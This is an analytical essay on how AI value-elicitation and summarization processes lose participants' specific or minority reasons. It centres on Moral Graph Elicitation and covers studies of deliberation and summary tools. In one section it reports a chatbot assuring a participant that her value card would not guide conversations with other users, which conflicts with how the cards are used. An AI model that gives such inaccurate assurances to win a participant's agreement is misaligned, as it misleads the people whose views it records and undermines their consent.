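In her first answer, besides invoking Jesus and calling abortion murder, she said that life is sacred to God and that the baby feels pain and has a soul. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she cited the commandment against killing and argued that God never exempted babies from it, although people in ancient times had ways to abort them. She described the scare at college only after that. She said she would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about myself".

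The chatbot made her words more general before there was any card. In its first reply, it turned what Jesus would want into "aligning actions according to religious teachings", and it later referred to the Bible as "religious texts". It also seems to have misread her. She said that what stood out from the scare was how frightened and worried she had been, and that she hadn't considered the full outcome. She was probably describing a mistake, but the chatbot concluded that she pays attention to her own fear and worry when she makes decisions.

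| What she said | What the card has | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faith should guide the choice | Situations where religious beliefs guide decisions; actions that align with them | Kept |
| Jesus, God, the Bible | "Religious beliefs" and "religious principles" | Generalized |
| She failed to consider the full outcome of her actions | Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs | Changed |
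| Life is sacred, the baby has a soul, and God forbids killing | Nothing | Dropped |
| She thinks of how others would feel | Nothing | Dropped |
| She was scared and self-concerned, and has since matured in her faith | Nothing | Dropped |
| The card should apply only to Christians | "The user", whatever their religion | Dropped |
| Nothing | Feelings of loyalty and blessing | Added |

Some of this is deliberate, since the process is meant to find the values behind slogans, and its designers count "abortion is murder" as a slogan. But the sacredness of life looks like a value even by their definition, because a person can make choices based on it and this participant doesn't seem to hold it for the sake of anything else. In its first reply, the chatbot said that she seemed to value life as sacred. It then asked about decisions in which her faith had guided her, and the card doesn't mention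 the sacredness of life.

The card also loses most of what the interview was designed to find. When the chatbot asked the participant what she attends to, she mentioned other people's feelings, the full outcome of her actions and the guidance of the Bible. These answers are already close to attentional policies, but the card drops the first and alters the other two.

The card puts little in their place. Three of its four policies mention "religious beliefs" and the fourth mentions "religious principles", so the list adds little to the title. Meaning Labs' *Our Tech*, an online description of the method by its designers, claims that a card contains the nuances of how a value balances concerns, but this card names no concerns to balance.

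Neither the participant nor the chatbot had used the words "loyalty" or "blessing". GPT-4 may have added them as a guess at how a devout person feels, or the software may have matched her to a card that GPT-4 wrote for someone else.

The format didn't force these losses. Using only what she said, a model could have written a card with policies like these:

- TEACHINGS in the Bible that bear on the choice
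- THE LIFE AND SOUL of the unborn child
- EFFECTS on other people, as well as on the person choosing
- MOMENTS when fear or self-concern hides the full outcome

The participant was American, so her card can't be an example of Western norms displacing non-Western ones. It is better evidence of a tendency toward generic wording, because an observant Muslim or Hindu could have received the same card.

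A language model also produces vague wording in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), where it infers what raters value from how they judged examples. For an example about selling everything to follow Jesus, the model suggested that the rater might believe in "a spiritual or higher purpose". It also made a more specific suggestion, that the rater might see the act as a commandment. Vagueness is easier to excuse here because the model was guessing from judgements, whereas the woman in the interview had said exactly whose commandments she meant.

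### Whose conversations the card would guide

The participant objected to one of the losses. She said the card was exactly right as long as the user was a Christian, but that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their religion would violate her own, because she believes those religions are false.

The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her values and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She still refused. It then told her that the process was about how ChatGPT would interact with her specifically, and asked whether the card was accurate for those interactions. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript ends with the card unchanged.

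This assurance conflicts with the purpose of the process. Canonical cards go into a shared graph, where other participants vote on them. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest training a model by identifying the moral context of a user's message, looking up the highest-ranked value for that context, and rating possible replies by how well they follow it. No one checks who wrote the card at any point. In its 2023 report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute says it wants to make "one fine-tuned model" for people of all ideologies and cultures. The paper mentions separate personalized models only as a fallback for conflicts that the graph can't resolve.

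She agreed to a use of her card that nobody was planning. The paper doesn't include the chatbot's instructions, so it is unclear whether the designers wrote this assurance or GPT-4 made it up.

If ChatGPT applied the card to a Muslim user as planned, it would help that user adhere to Islam, which she had told the chatbot three times she couldn't support. The card is therefore worse than incomplete, because following it would mean doing something she believes is wrong.

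The designers could reasonably reply that the question came from a Christian girl, so the card would mostly guide conversations with Christians. They could also reply that the graph can record such conditions, because each link applies in a stated context, such as "when advising someone in distress". A context like "when the user is a Christian" would have recorded the participant's condition well. But a model generates the contexts from the question, and participants see them only when they vote, so she couldn't add one.

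The second reply is correct that a developer has good reasons not to build a public chatbot that tells Muslims their God is false, and most participants would probably have voted against her condition. But the rewriting removed the condition before anyone could vote on it, so the graph doesn't record that a participant held this view or that others rejected it.

### How the software merges cards

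Before a new card can join the pool of canonical cards, a model compares it with similar cards using four criteria, each of which has a weakness.

| Two cards match only if | A difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Following either list of policies means attending to exactly the same things | The lists may already have lost what distinguished the participants |
| Each author would feel that the other's card fully captures what they care about | The model predicts this, and the procedure never shows an author both cards |
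| The cards have about the same level of detail | Two vague cards pass easily |
| Both authors would see any difference as an oversight and agree to update both cards | No step in the procedure updates the older card |

These strict criteria protect details that are still on a card. If the mother in the homework example had a card that named her husband's elder brother, it wouldn't match a card about supportive guidance, because the two cards list different things to attend to.

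The criteria can't preserve details that the model has already removed. Suppose a Muslim participant says that the girl should do what the Quran requires, and he also gets a card about religious adherence. His card and the Christian woman's would pass all four tests, even though she thinks his religion is false. Merging the cards would be correct based on their text, but it would misrepresent the two participants. Comparing their original answers would have avoided this error.

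The order in which people take part also matters, because only the first participant with a given value adds to the graph a card written from their own interview. Afterwards, 95% of participants told the researchers that their merged card represented them well.

Because the software compares each new card only with canonical cards, two participants can share a card without anyone having compared their own versions. This allows some drift. Suppose, for illustration, that the model accepted any card with an embedding similarity of at least 0.9 to the canonical one. A card at that limit is at an angle θ of about 26° from it. Two such cards on opposite sides of the canonical card are 2θ apart, and their similarity is

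cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1 = 2 × 0.81 − 1 = 0.62

The actual process relies on the model's judgement instead of a fixed limit, and the paper doesn't report how similar merged cards were.

About 485 of the 500 participants reached a card, and the final graph has 85 values, or nearly six people per value. If the appendix describes the procedure correctly and every canonical card ended up in the graph, only 85 participants contributed a card based on their own interview. The other 400 or so, more than four in five, saw a card that the model had written from someone else's interview. If the software dropped some canonical cards before the final count, fewer people saw a card based on someone else's interview.

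The averages leave out a good deal of variation. A model searched the interviews for participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, and found 60. Their cards covered 20 values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came from 22% of the interviews, or about 13. The other 47 were spread over 19 values, an average of two or three each. Two of these participants picked at random would have between about a 6% and 13% chance of having the same card, depending on how evenly the 47 were spread.

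Twenty values among 60 people is a much finer division than "pro-life" and "pro-choice", so the process doesn't give everyone the same card. Merging probably adds little homogenization, since the cards it combines are already near-duplicates. If cultural content disappears, most of it is probably lost earlier, when the model writes the card.

### From obedience to conscience

"Religious Adherence" is in a branch of the moral graph about religion, where the winning value is "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under this value, ChatGPT should consider a user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues consider it less ideological than the values it beat and say participants widely endorsed it as wiser.

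The winning card could clarify what religious participants cared about. The woman in the interview described personal growth when she said she had matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. Someone who obeys a rule without understanding it might well see a more reflective faith as an improvement. The software picks stories about values close to each participant's own, so the voters in this branch were probably religious too, and the result doesn't look like a secular majority outvoting believers.

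But her growth went in the other direction. At college she would have followed her own judgement, and she now thinks this would have been wrong. She told the chatbot that when Christians don't know what to do, the Bible tells them. Conscience isn't the same as self-interest, but she seems to think people should use scripture to correct their own judgement. A card that stresses personal conscience would point the girl towards something this participant doesn't fully trust.

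Under the paper's definition of wisdom, a wiser value is supposed to make the other one unnecessary, which gives a way to test the change. If a girl's conscience agrees with her church, the two cards lead to the same advice and nobody needs both. But her conscience may well permit an abortion that her church forbids. The advice then differs, and someone who values obedience still needs the obedience card.

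Klingefjord and colleagues also distinguish a gain in wisdom from a "shift in focus", where a person decides that something fundamentally different matters. Their example is moving from igniting a child's curiosity to fostering a healthy family. For anyone who values obedience in itself, moving from obedience to conscience looks like a shift in focus. A value that balanced the two would include guidance on when one should yield to the other. Catholic teaching tries to provide this guidance by instructing people to follow their conscience but to form it by the Church's teaching. The paper's description of "Faith-anchored personal growth" includes no such guidance.

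The stories might have hidden this difference from voters. To write one, GPT-4 first states what the two values were "really about", which assumes they share a purpose, and then what the character learned. In the one story the paper prints, discipline and curiosity were both about achievement and personal growth. The narrator often felt "exhausted and uninspired" when relying on discipline, so a reader has some reason to prefer curiosity before the narrator discovers it. The paper doesn't print the story that led from obedience to conscience, but if it followed the same pattern, it gave obedience some further purpose that conscience could serve better.

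The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes in a footnote that a rule doesn't always have an underlying value. In that case, it says, the chatbot tends to find something else that really matters to the participant. The resulting card could be accurate but omit the commitment the participant came to express.

It's also unclear how many people "widely endorsed" refers to. Each participant judged three stories, so the trial had at most 1,500 votes. That is an average of at most 15 votes for each of the 100 links, and fewer if some votes went to stories that never produced a link. The paper gives no count for this branch, but the votes that put its winner on top probably came from dozens of people at most.

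The claim that the winner is less ideological is also doubtful. The prompt for rating opening answers defined an answer as ideological if it echoed slogans, made strong judgements about other people's lives or tried to persuade. Almost any statement of a religious duty makes a strong judgement about how other people should live, so it tends to count as ideological, while a statement that everyone should follow their own conscience is less likely to.

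However, "conscience" is also a political term in the abortion debate. *Abortion Values Primer* (2022), a messaging guide from the National Women's Law Center, which opposes abortion bans, explains "Faith" as each person following "their own beliefs, faith, and conscience" in decisions about pregnancy. Opponents of abortion also appeal to conscience, for example to defend doctors who refuse to perform one. Still, in advice to a girl deciding whether to have an abortion, the winning card's wording is close to the campaign language of the side that opposes bans, and the participant had said that she left that side.

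Klingefjord and colleagues call "Informed Autonomy" an expert value in the abortion scenario because it was the most common value among women who had considered an abortion. But about 47 of the 60 interviews with these women led to other values, probably including the interview with the woman who had the "Religious Adherence" card. As the researchers added more votes, "Informed Autonomy" rose toward the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes, so its success depended partly on how they counted.

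Some evidence suggests that models are biased in this direction. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, evaluated 20 models on 807 questions. Other language models graded the answers, once by pluralistic criteria and once by Christian ones. Scores were about 17 points lower by the Christian criteria, and 31 points lower on faith and spirituality. The paper calls the models' default "Procedural Secularism", meaning they avoid theological commitments, put individual autonomy first, and use therapeutic or consensus language. "Faith-anchored personal growth" fits that description fairly well.

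However, the study is weak support. Scores would probably fall under any narrower criteria, including Muslim or Marxist ones, so the drop doesn't show a bias against Christianity in particular. The lead researchers work for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, so they have an interest in the result. They also tested the advice models give, which may differ from how a model writes up someone else's values.

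Participants may also have preferred conscience because they were deciding what a chatbot should say. A person could think that a pastor should insist on obedience but that ChatGPT, which doesn't know the girl or her church, shouldn't. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the best values for a model may differ from the best values for a person in the same position. If participants voted for this reason, the graph shows sensible caution about AI and shouldn't be read as a finding about which kind of faith is wiser.

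The move to conscience may have clarified what some participants valued, but it replaced one value with another for those who value obedience for its own sake. The American trial can't show how many people were in each group, though a breakdown of the vote by denomination would help.

### Participants outside the United States

Votes from other countries would help more. If Nigerian Muslims or Filipino Catholics also judged that moving from obedience to conscience was a gain in wisdom, that would be good evidence that the move clarifies something widely shared. If they judged the reverse move to be the gain, the American result would look like a local preference.

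Klingefjord and colleagues used only American participants because of cost. The Meaning Alignment Institute had planned a global run with 100 questions instead of three, and estimated in 2023 that recruiting participants and running the models would cost $50,000. A later project page on Manifund, a fundraising site for charitable projects, describes four to six months of work to train a model on a moral graph. Its budget covers computing, salaries and crowd workers to evaluate the model, but not interviews about people's values. None of these documents reports results from another country.

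A run abroad would also test how well the cards are written, which may matter more than the votes. In an English interview with an American Christian, GPT-4 replaced Jesus and the Bible with "religious beliefs", even though Christianity must be very well represented in its training data. It might do the same or worse with a less familiar religion, or with an interview in Hausa. But an unfamiliar practice might stand out more and so stay in the card. Newer models may also write more specific cards than GPT-4 did.

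One interview can show that a model may drop a participant's central commitments even when she has stated them plainly and objected to the result, but not how often this happens. Klingefjord and colleagues give no count of lost content for the other 484 or so cards. The institute says it has released data on participants' contributions. If the data include the interviews, researchers could check a random sample of 100 by hand for authorities and duties that participants mentioned but their cards omit. This would estimate the share of participants affected to within about ten percentage points, though only for Americans.

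## Whether summaries keep minority and culturally specific statements

Writing rules for a chatbot from hundreds of value cards requires summarizing them, and the summary loses information even if every card is faithful to its author. Space is limited, so summaries usually keep points that many participants made over points that few made. With one exception from Israel and Palestine, most of the research on this concerns political opinions, so it applies to value statements only by analogy.

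### One rule, several reasons

Suppose an organiser asks 100 people what a chatbot should do when a 16-year-old girl says she wants to leave school. All 100 think it should tell her to talk to her family first, but for different reasons.

| Main reason | People |
| --- | --- |
| Her parents know her best | 41 |
| Her family can support her whatever she decides | 33 |
| Talking it over may stop a hasty decision | 18 |
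| The decision belongs to the elders of her family | 8 |

A summary limited to three reasons might read, "Participants agreed that the girl should talk to her family, who know her well, can support her and can help her avoid a hasty choice." This states the conclusion of all 100 people accurately but gives the wrong reasons for eight of them.

The reason omitted from the summary matters if the family says no. Under the first three reasons, the girl can make up her own mind once she has heard her family's advice, but under the omitted fourth, the elders have decided and the chatbot shouldn't help her bypass them. A developer who read only the summary would write the next rule without knowing that anyone held this view.

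If those eight people had opposed the rule, the summary might well have mentioned them, since "a small minority disagreed" is short enough to include. People who agree with the majority for an unusual reason don't get even that brief mention. Losing a rare reason for a majority opinion is therefore a different risk from losing a minority opinion, and researchers have hardly measured it, though they have measured the loss of minority opinions several times.

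Culturally specific reasons are especially at risk of being left out when international consultations are summarized, because a reason that everyone in one country gives can still be rare overall. OpenAI's 2025 exercise had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, so a reason given by every participant from one country and nobody else would come from only about 5% of participants.

### Statements for groups of five

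In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for small groups to agree on. Their experiments included 5,734 adults in the UK.

In a typical round, five people each wrote a private opinion, averaging 65 words, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule used the predictions to choose the best. Participants then ranked the leading drafts, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked new drafts that took the criticisms into account.

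Participants preferred the machine's first statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus. Outside raters found no significant difference between the machine's and the mediators' statements in whether they included the minority's view.

To measure minority influence more closely, Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and group statements into embeddings and placed each one on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated a weight w in

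statement = w × minority opinion + (1 − w) × majority opinion

The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight in the first statements was 0.29. Its weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, this moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, slightly closer to the minority than weighting by group share would put it.

This is good evidence that the machine didn't simply side with the majority. But the line shows only how far a text is for or against a proposal, not why. In the example about leaving school, everyone is for the rule, so there would be no minority to weigh, and the measure would miss the loss of the elders. Even where people disagree, a statement can move toward the middle by mentioning that some people object, without giving their reasons.

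Small groups also make the task easier. Five opinions of 65 words come to 325 words, and the machine's statements averaged 126 words in the comparison with human mediators, so it didn't have to leave much out. Everyone could also object to the draft. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of at most five. They suggest that newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once, but a statement of the same length would then have about one word for every eight people.

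Participants' own views tended to move toward the majority, as Sharoff (2026) also points out in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. If people had switched sides at random, majorities would have shrunk more often, because they have more members to lose. But groups whose statements leaned further toward the majority didn't move further in that direction, so the wording may not be the cause.

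*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes that minorities influenced group statements only on average, so some groups' statements may have ignored them. It looks for a voting rule that would guarantee minorities some influence. Such a rule would help people who dislike a statement, but not the eight people in the example, who agree with its conclusion.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. This objection seems especially relevant to value statements, because training a system to maximize endorsement rewards it for leaving out any reason that only some members accept. However, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a different prompt could have the machine describe where people disagree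 instead.

### Hundreds of opinions in one summary

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of much larger groups. The researchers asked 300 Americans for their opinion on each of ten questions, 3,000 opinions in total. Five questions were about supporting or opposing a policy, such as accepting more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Eighteen models then summarized sets of 10 to 300 opinions. The prompt asked for an overall summary and didn't mention rare views.

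The researchers recruited another 4,500 people. Each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a model's summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. They also compared it with a second summary. The researchers then trained a small language model on 3,600 of these responses to predict people's judgements, and used it to judge the summaries in the main experiment.

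The judge's scores for representation had a correlation of 0.47 with people's own scores on the 900 responses held back for testing. This was higher than the correlation for general-purpose models, but it fell to 0.20 on two new topics. The judge can probably detect differences between large groups of opinions, but its score for any single opinion is unreliable.

The models' overall scores were close, ranging from 0.550 for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers made this scale by compressing a range from −1 to 7, so the whole spread equals about 0.6 of a point on the five-point rating scale.

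Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to use larger sets. But 100 answers to one question probably already contain most of the common points, so a summary of them would suit the next 200 people about as well.

The low scores for sets of ten are harder to explain, because a summary of ten opinions should have the most room for each. The cause may be that the judge was trained on ratings from people who hadn't contributed to the summaries. It therefore learned to score how well a summary represents an outsider, whose view a summary of ten opinions will often miss. Whatever the cause, an average score can't show how many rare points disappeared as the sets grew.

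The researchers looked at minority opinions directly in two further samples of 1,000 Americans, one on tariffs and one on AI in people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from most people's. They also used software to find outliers, meaning opinions whose embeddings were unusually far from their neighbours. For tariffs, they searched separately among people who were positive, negative and neutral, and took the most isolated tenth of each group.

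This search is the closest the study comes to testing rare reasons, because the outliers shared a position with many others but held it for different reasons. One participant, for example, liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race and ethnicity. The researchers later repeated the search on all ten original questions.

| Group compared with everyone else | Shortfall in representation (0 to 1) | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
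| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-described minority, tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.6 |
| Self-described minority, AI | About 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Outliers, tariffs | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Outliers, AI | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Outliers, all ten questions | 0.036 | 0.3 |
| People chosen at random, all ten questions | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Across the ten questions, every model represented outliers less well, with shortfalls between 0.031 and 0.040. Since the weakest and strongest models had such similar shortfalls, newer models may not do much better unless someone asks them to look for rare views.

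The paper emphasizes that the outliers' shortfall is 34 times that of people chosen at random. But a random group should have a shortfall of almost zero, so dividing by it gives a large number even when the outliers' shortfall is small. The outliers' average shortfall of 0.3 points is modest, but it could mean either that summaries represent every outlier slightly worse or that one outlier in ten loses three points while the rest lose nothing. The second would be much more serious for the people affected.

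The method also accounts for some of the shortfall. An outlier is an opinion unlike the others, so any short summary of the others will probably be unlike it too, whoever writes it. The random comparison rules out group size as the explanation, but not this effect. The study has no human-written summaries. A fairer test would have people summarize the same opinions within the same word limit, then check whether they leave out as many outliers.

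Most people who felt they were in a minority did not have unusual reasons. The overlap figures imply that 18 of the 1,000 participants in the tariff sample were in both groups, compared with about 12 expected by chance. An organiser therefore can't find rare reasons by asking participants whether they think their views are unusual.

Neither definition of a minority is based on culture, and all the participants were in the United States. A rare statement may reflect a personal quirk or a duty that a whole community recognises, and distance between embeddings doesn't distinguish the two. One outlier on the AI question, for example, was someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. The study is good evidence that summaries favour common opinions, but it doesn't measure how many cultural reasons they leave out.

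### Consultations in several languages

Translation can hide differences between participants before a model summarizes their statements. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, uses the term "concept collapse" for treating concepts from different political cultures as equivalent because they look similar. One example comes from Schaffer's fieldwork in Senegal, where Wolof speakers used *demokaraasi* to mean something closer to community solidarity and collective security than to a choice between candidates. If a model translated the word as "democracy", a summary could report agreement between people who want different things. Zaghouani argues from such cases and doesn't measure how common they are.

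Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measured how summaries treat speakers of different languages. They had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write English summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Each model summarized each debate twice, once from the original multilingual transcript and once from the official English translation. Another model extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker, and software compared this with the original speech.

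Scoring each speaker separately catches errors that ordinary similarity scores miss. In a made-up debate about buying doughnuts for an office, a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions scored 0.72 on a standard measure, while a legitimate paraphrase scored 0.62. When Cunningham and colleagues scored each speaker separately, the swapped version fell to 0.50 and the paraphrase scored higher, at 0.56.

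They found that summaries were less faithful to speakers of languages with less text online, most clearly in the two Claude models. To their surprise, this also happened when the models worked from the official English translations. They suggest that the translations had already lost content, since the Parliament often translated through a third language.

The measure itself may be a better explanation. In both cases, the software compared English text with a speech in its original language, using an embedding model that probably works less well for languages with little training data. Even a perfect English summary of such a speech could score lower. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge the limits of multilingual embeddings. Comparing the summaries with the official English translations instead would help separate the two explanations.

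The order of speeches had a larger effect than language. Models tended to neglect speakers in the middle of a debate, and two smaller models left many of them out entirely. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference. Summarizing each speech first and then combining the summaries helped, but didn't close the language gap.

In the American study of opinion summaries, the order of the opinions had no consistent effect on the two models tested, perhaps because short opinions are easier to handle than speeches. The risk is still worth checking in an international consultation, because if an organiser sorted the answers by country, a model that underrepresented the middle of its input would underrepresent the countries placed there.

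People may also disagree about how much space a summary should give a small country. *Towards Effective E-Participation of Citizens in the European Union* (2025) describes a chatbot that translates and combines responses to EU consultations. One test user, who got answers only from Germany and Slovakia, understood why Germany was included but not why Slovakia was. Another would rather have had three points from three countries than a majority from one.

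*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant multilingual case, a 2024 consultation that asked more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders about their values. Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's. Software selected statements with broad support, GPT-4 models condensed them, and native speakers reviewed the results before a final vote.

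In small blind tests, native speakers of Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic chose the set of statements that best reflected the content, culture and language of the originals. They always chose sets that a model had written from instructions and examples in their own language. The paper gives no numbers for these tests, so they are suggestive at most, but they fit the critics' concern about English as a working language.

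After separate dialogues with three groups, the project listed values that all of them shared. Under "Equality", it put these statements:

| Group | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| Israeli Jews | Every person has the right to equal rights, regardless of origin or nationality (shortened) |
| Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza | Promoting justice and equality among individuals |
| Palestinian citizens of Israel | Justice, equality and liberation for all |

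Only one group's statement includes "liberation", which has a particular political meaning in this conflict. The heading keeps what all three statements share, so someone who read only the list of shared values would not learn that one group had asked for liberation. The paper doesn't specify whether a person or a model chose the headings, but it warns that they capture only an abstract common thread and prints the full statements beside them.

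Much of the loss in such a process probably happens before a model writes anything. One of the two selection methods ranked each statement by its support in the group that liked it least. A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in another scores 40, while a bland one with 85% support everywhere scores 85. Konya and colleagues accept that selecting for agreement may favour "anodyne or abstract statements".

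Summaries can still keep specific demands. A call to end the occupation and settlement expansion had at least 84% support in every group, though the participants were peacebuilders and probably had more in common than the wider publics do.

During the live joint dialogue, participants voted on machine translations that no human had checked. Konya and colleagues told participants this and acknowledge that the translations may have lost some meaning, but they didn't measure how much. A Hebrew speaker who voted against an Arabic speaker's statement may have been objecting to the translation.

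## Whether participants notice the loss, and what their approval shows

Few participants objected in the US trial of Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), though one would expect people to object if a model removed things they cared about from their value statements. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and count this as evidence that the process is legitimate. Their survey is the main evidence on approval in value elicitation. Most research on whether people notice a model's influence concerns opinion essays, so it applies to value cards only by analogy.

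### The questions behind the figures

| Figure | What participants judged | Their answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89.1% | The process, or the values they had submitted and voted for | It represented them well |
| 95% | The canonical card that stood for their own | It represented them well |
| 89% | Their value's place next to two others in the moral graph | It was fair |

The paper gives the exact wording of only one question about representation: "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" Participants answered from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 or 5 as agreement. The 89.1% probably comes from this question, though the paper doesn't link the two. The question combines submitted values with voted-for values, so a participant with a poor card could still agree because she liked the values she had voted for.

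The paper describes the 89% figure inconsistently. According to the main text, participants saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether their value's position was fair. The abstract presents the same figure as agreement that the whole graph was fair, although the question showed each participant only three of its 85 values. An appendix claims that people whose value lost endorsed the winning value over their own, but people can consider a result fair and still prefer the value that lost. The main text gives the most detail, so its description is probably accurate.

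Approval didn't vary with how ideological a participant's opening answer was. This may be the survey's best evidence for defenders of rewriting, since the participants who gave the most ideological answers had the most reason to feel that the chatbot was trying to convert them. But the same result would occur if almost everyone found the survey question easy to agree with.

For comparison, the researchers ran two consultations on Polis, an online tool where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Each had 300 participants, representative of the US population. One repeated the Collective Constitutional AI project, using 25 of its starting statements and the question "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" The other asked about the Christian girl considering an abortion and started with 25 opening answers from the MGE trial. MGE scored higher on every question the researchers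 considered relevant.

Polis keeps statements as people typed them, so this is some evidence that keeping people's own words isn't enough to make them feel represented. But a chatbot also interviewed MGE participants about their lives and thanked them for their answers, whereas people on Polis can take part just by voting. MGE participants seem to have enjoyed the attention. One told the Meaning Alignment Institute, "I really liked this. I wish I could do more." The higher scores could reflect the interview, the cards or both. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed a group that had the same interview but kept their own words as the record.

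Neither the paper nor the institute's account reports asking participants whether their card left out anything important, or whether they would rather have put their own words on record. The institute claims that people endorse the cards as representing what they care about "even more than their prior responses", but it gives no figure for this and describes no question that compared the two.

The institute found that Republicans endorsed their values more strongly than Democrats did. Neither account compares religions, ethnic groups or immigrants with other Americans, and an overall figure can hide a small group that the process served badly. Suppose 30 of the 500 participants held culturally specific values, and only half of them felt represented. Overall approval would still be 89.1% if about 92% of the other participants approved.

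The institute concedes that all these figures come from participants who judged the process without having used a model trained on its results. It expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

### Agreeing with a more general value

Suppose the mother in the homework example gets a card about involving the family in hard decisions. She thinks her husband's elder brother should settle the matter, which would involve the family, so she agrees that the card expresses what she cares about. The father who would sit down with his son could agree with the same card for his own reasons. The record would then no longer show that they disagree about who decides.

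Someone who holds a specific value will usually accept a more general one that follows from it. High approval would therefore be likely whether the cards were accurate and detailed or had lost most of their detail.

To learn anything from the approval rate, an organiser needs to know how often people approve of cards that have lost their specifics. If f is the share of cards that kept them, a is the approval rate for those cards, and b is the approval rate for the rest, then

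overall approval = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Suppose a is 95%. The share of cards that kept their specifics then depends heavily on b:

| Approval of cards that lost their specifics (b) | Share of cards that kept them, if overall approval is 89.1% |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 87% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 88% | 16% |

The trial didn't measure b. It could be high, because people readily accept general descriptions of themselves. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students identical personality sketches that they believed he had based on their own test answers. On average, they rated the sketch's accuracy above 4 out of 5. Value cards have a much better basis than Forer's sketch, since they come from an interview. But if most participants saw a canonical card that the model had written from someone else's interview, the 95% approval of merged cards could mean either that the matching was good or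 that the cards were general enough to suit many people.

The argument applies to a card that generalizes a value, but not to one that replaces it. "Wise mentors" doesn't follow from a duty to obey a religious leader, so someone who believes in that duty has a reason to reject the card. High approval is therefore better evidence that the model seldom replaced people's values than that it kept their details.

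People also reject some true statements for being too weak. A woman with three children would probably object to a form that recorded her as having "at least one child" if she thought the number mattered. A participant who expected her card to be a complete record might reject one that lacked detail. This probably depends on the question, since asking whether the card expresses what she cares about encourages her to say yes, while asking whether it leaves anything out would make her look for omissions.

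### Whether participants would have corrected their cards

MGE's rules for merging cards come closer to the right test, because a merged card has to "fully" capture what each author cares about. A card about family involvement wouldn't meet that standard for the mother. But a model applies the rule, and the researchers report only that 95% of participants felt the merged card represented them "well".

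Participants could ask for changes, so defenders can also reply that those who didn't were presumably content. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report how many people changed their cards. The one participant whose interview they print objected, and her card stayed the same.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested how much people correct text a model has written for them. They asked 1,501 UK adults about three political proposals each. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used one of these three answers to write a paragraph on the participant's behalf. The researchers told participants to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

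Participants edited only 23% of the model's paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor. Editing was more common in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, where Indian and American essay writers changed at least one accepted suggestion in about 60% of tasks, but those suggestions were only a few words long. A finished value card is more like a complete paragraph than one of these short suggestions.

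Participants may leave a text alone simply because it is good. Röttger and colleagues also asked participants which version they preferred for communicating their opinion, a comparison missing from the published accounts of MGE. Participants preferred the model's paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%. Of those who preferred the model's version, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written. They had already written their own paragraphs, so convenience doesn't easily explain the preference. This is the strongest evidence that rewriting can improve on a first answer, though it concerns political opinions.

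However, most participants preferred the model's paragraph even when the model had been given only their rating of how strongly they agreed with a proposal, not their reasons. The paragraph may often have matched their reasons anyway, since the arguments for and against a familiar policy are well known. But a preference for such a paragraph can't show that the model preserved the participant's own reasons, because it never received them. A participant with an unusual reason might have preferred the paragraph even though it gave a common reason instead.

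The researchers then had 10,017 other people rate the paragraphs without knowing which ones a model had helped to write. Participants seemed 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme, on scales of 0 to 100, in the model's paragraphs than in their own. They also seemed more educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. Participants seemed more alike as well, because ratings were less spread out on 22 of the 29 characteristics. For example, the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5.

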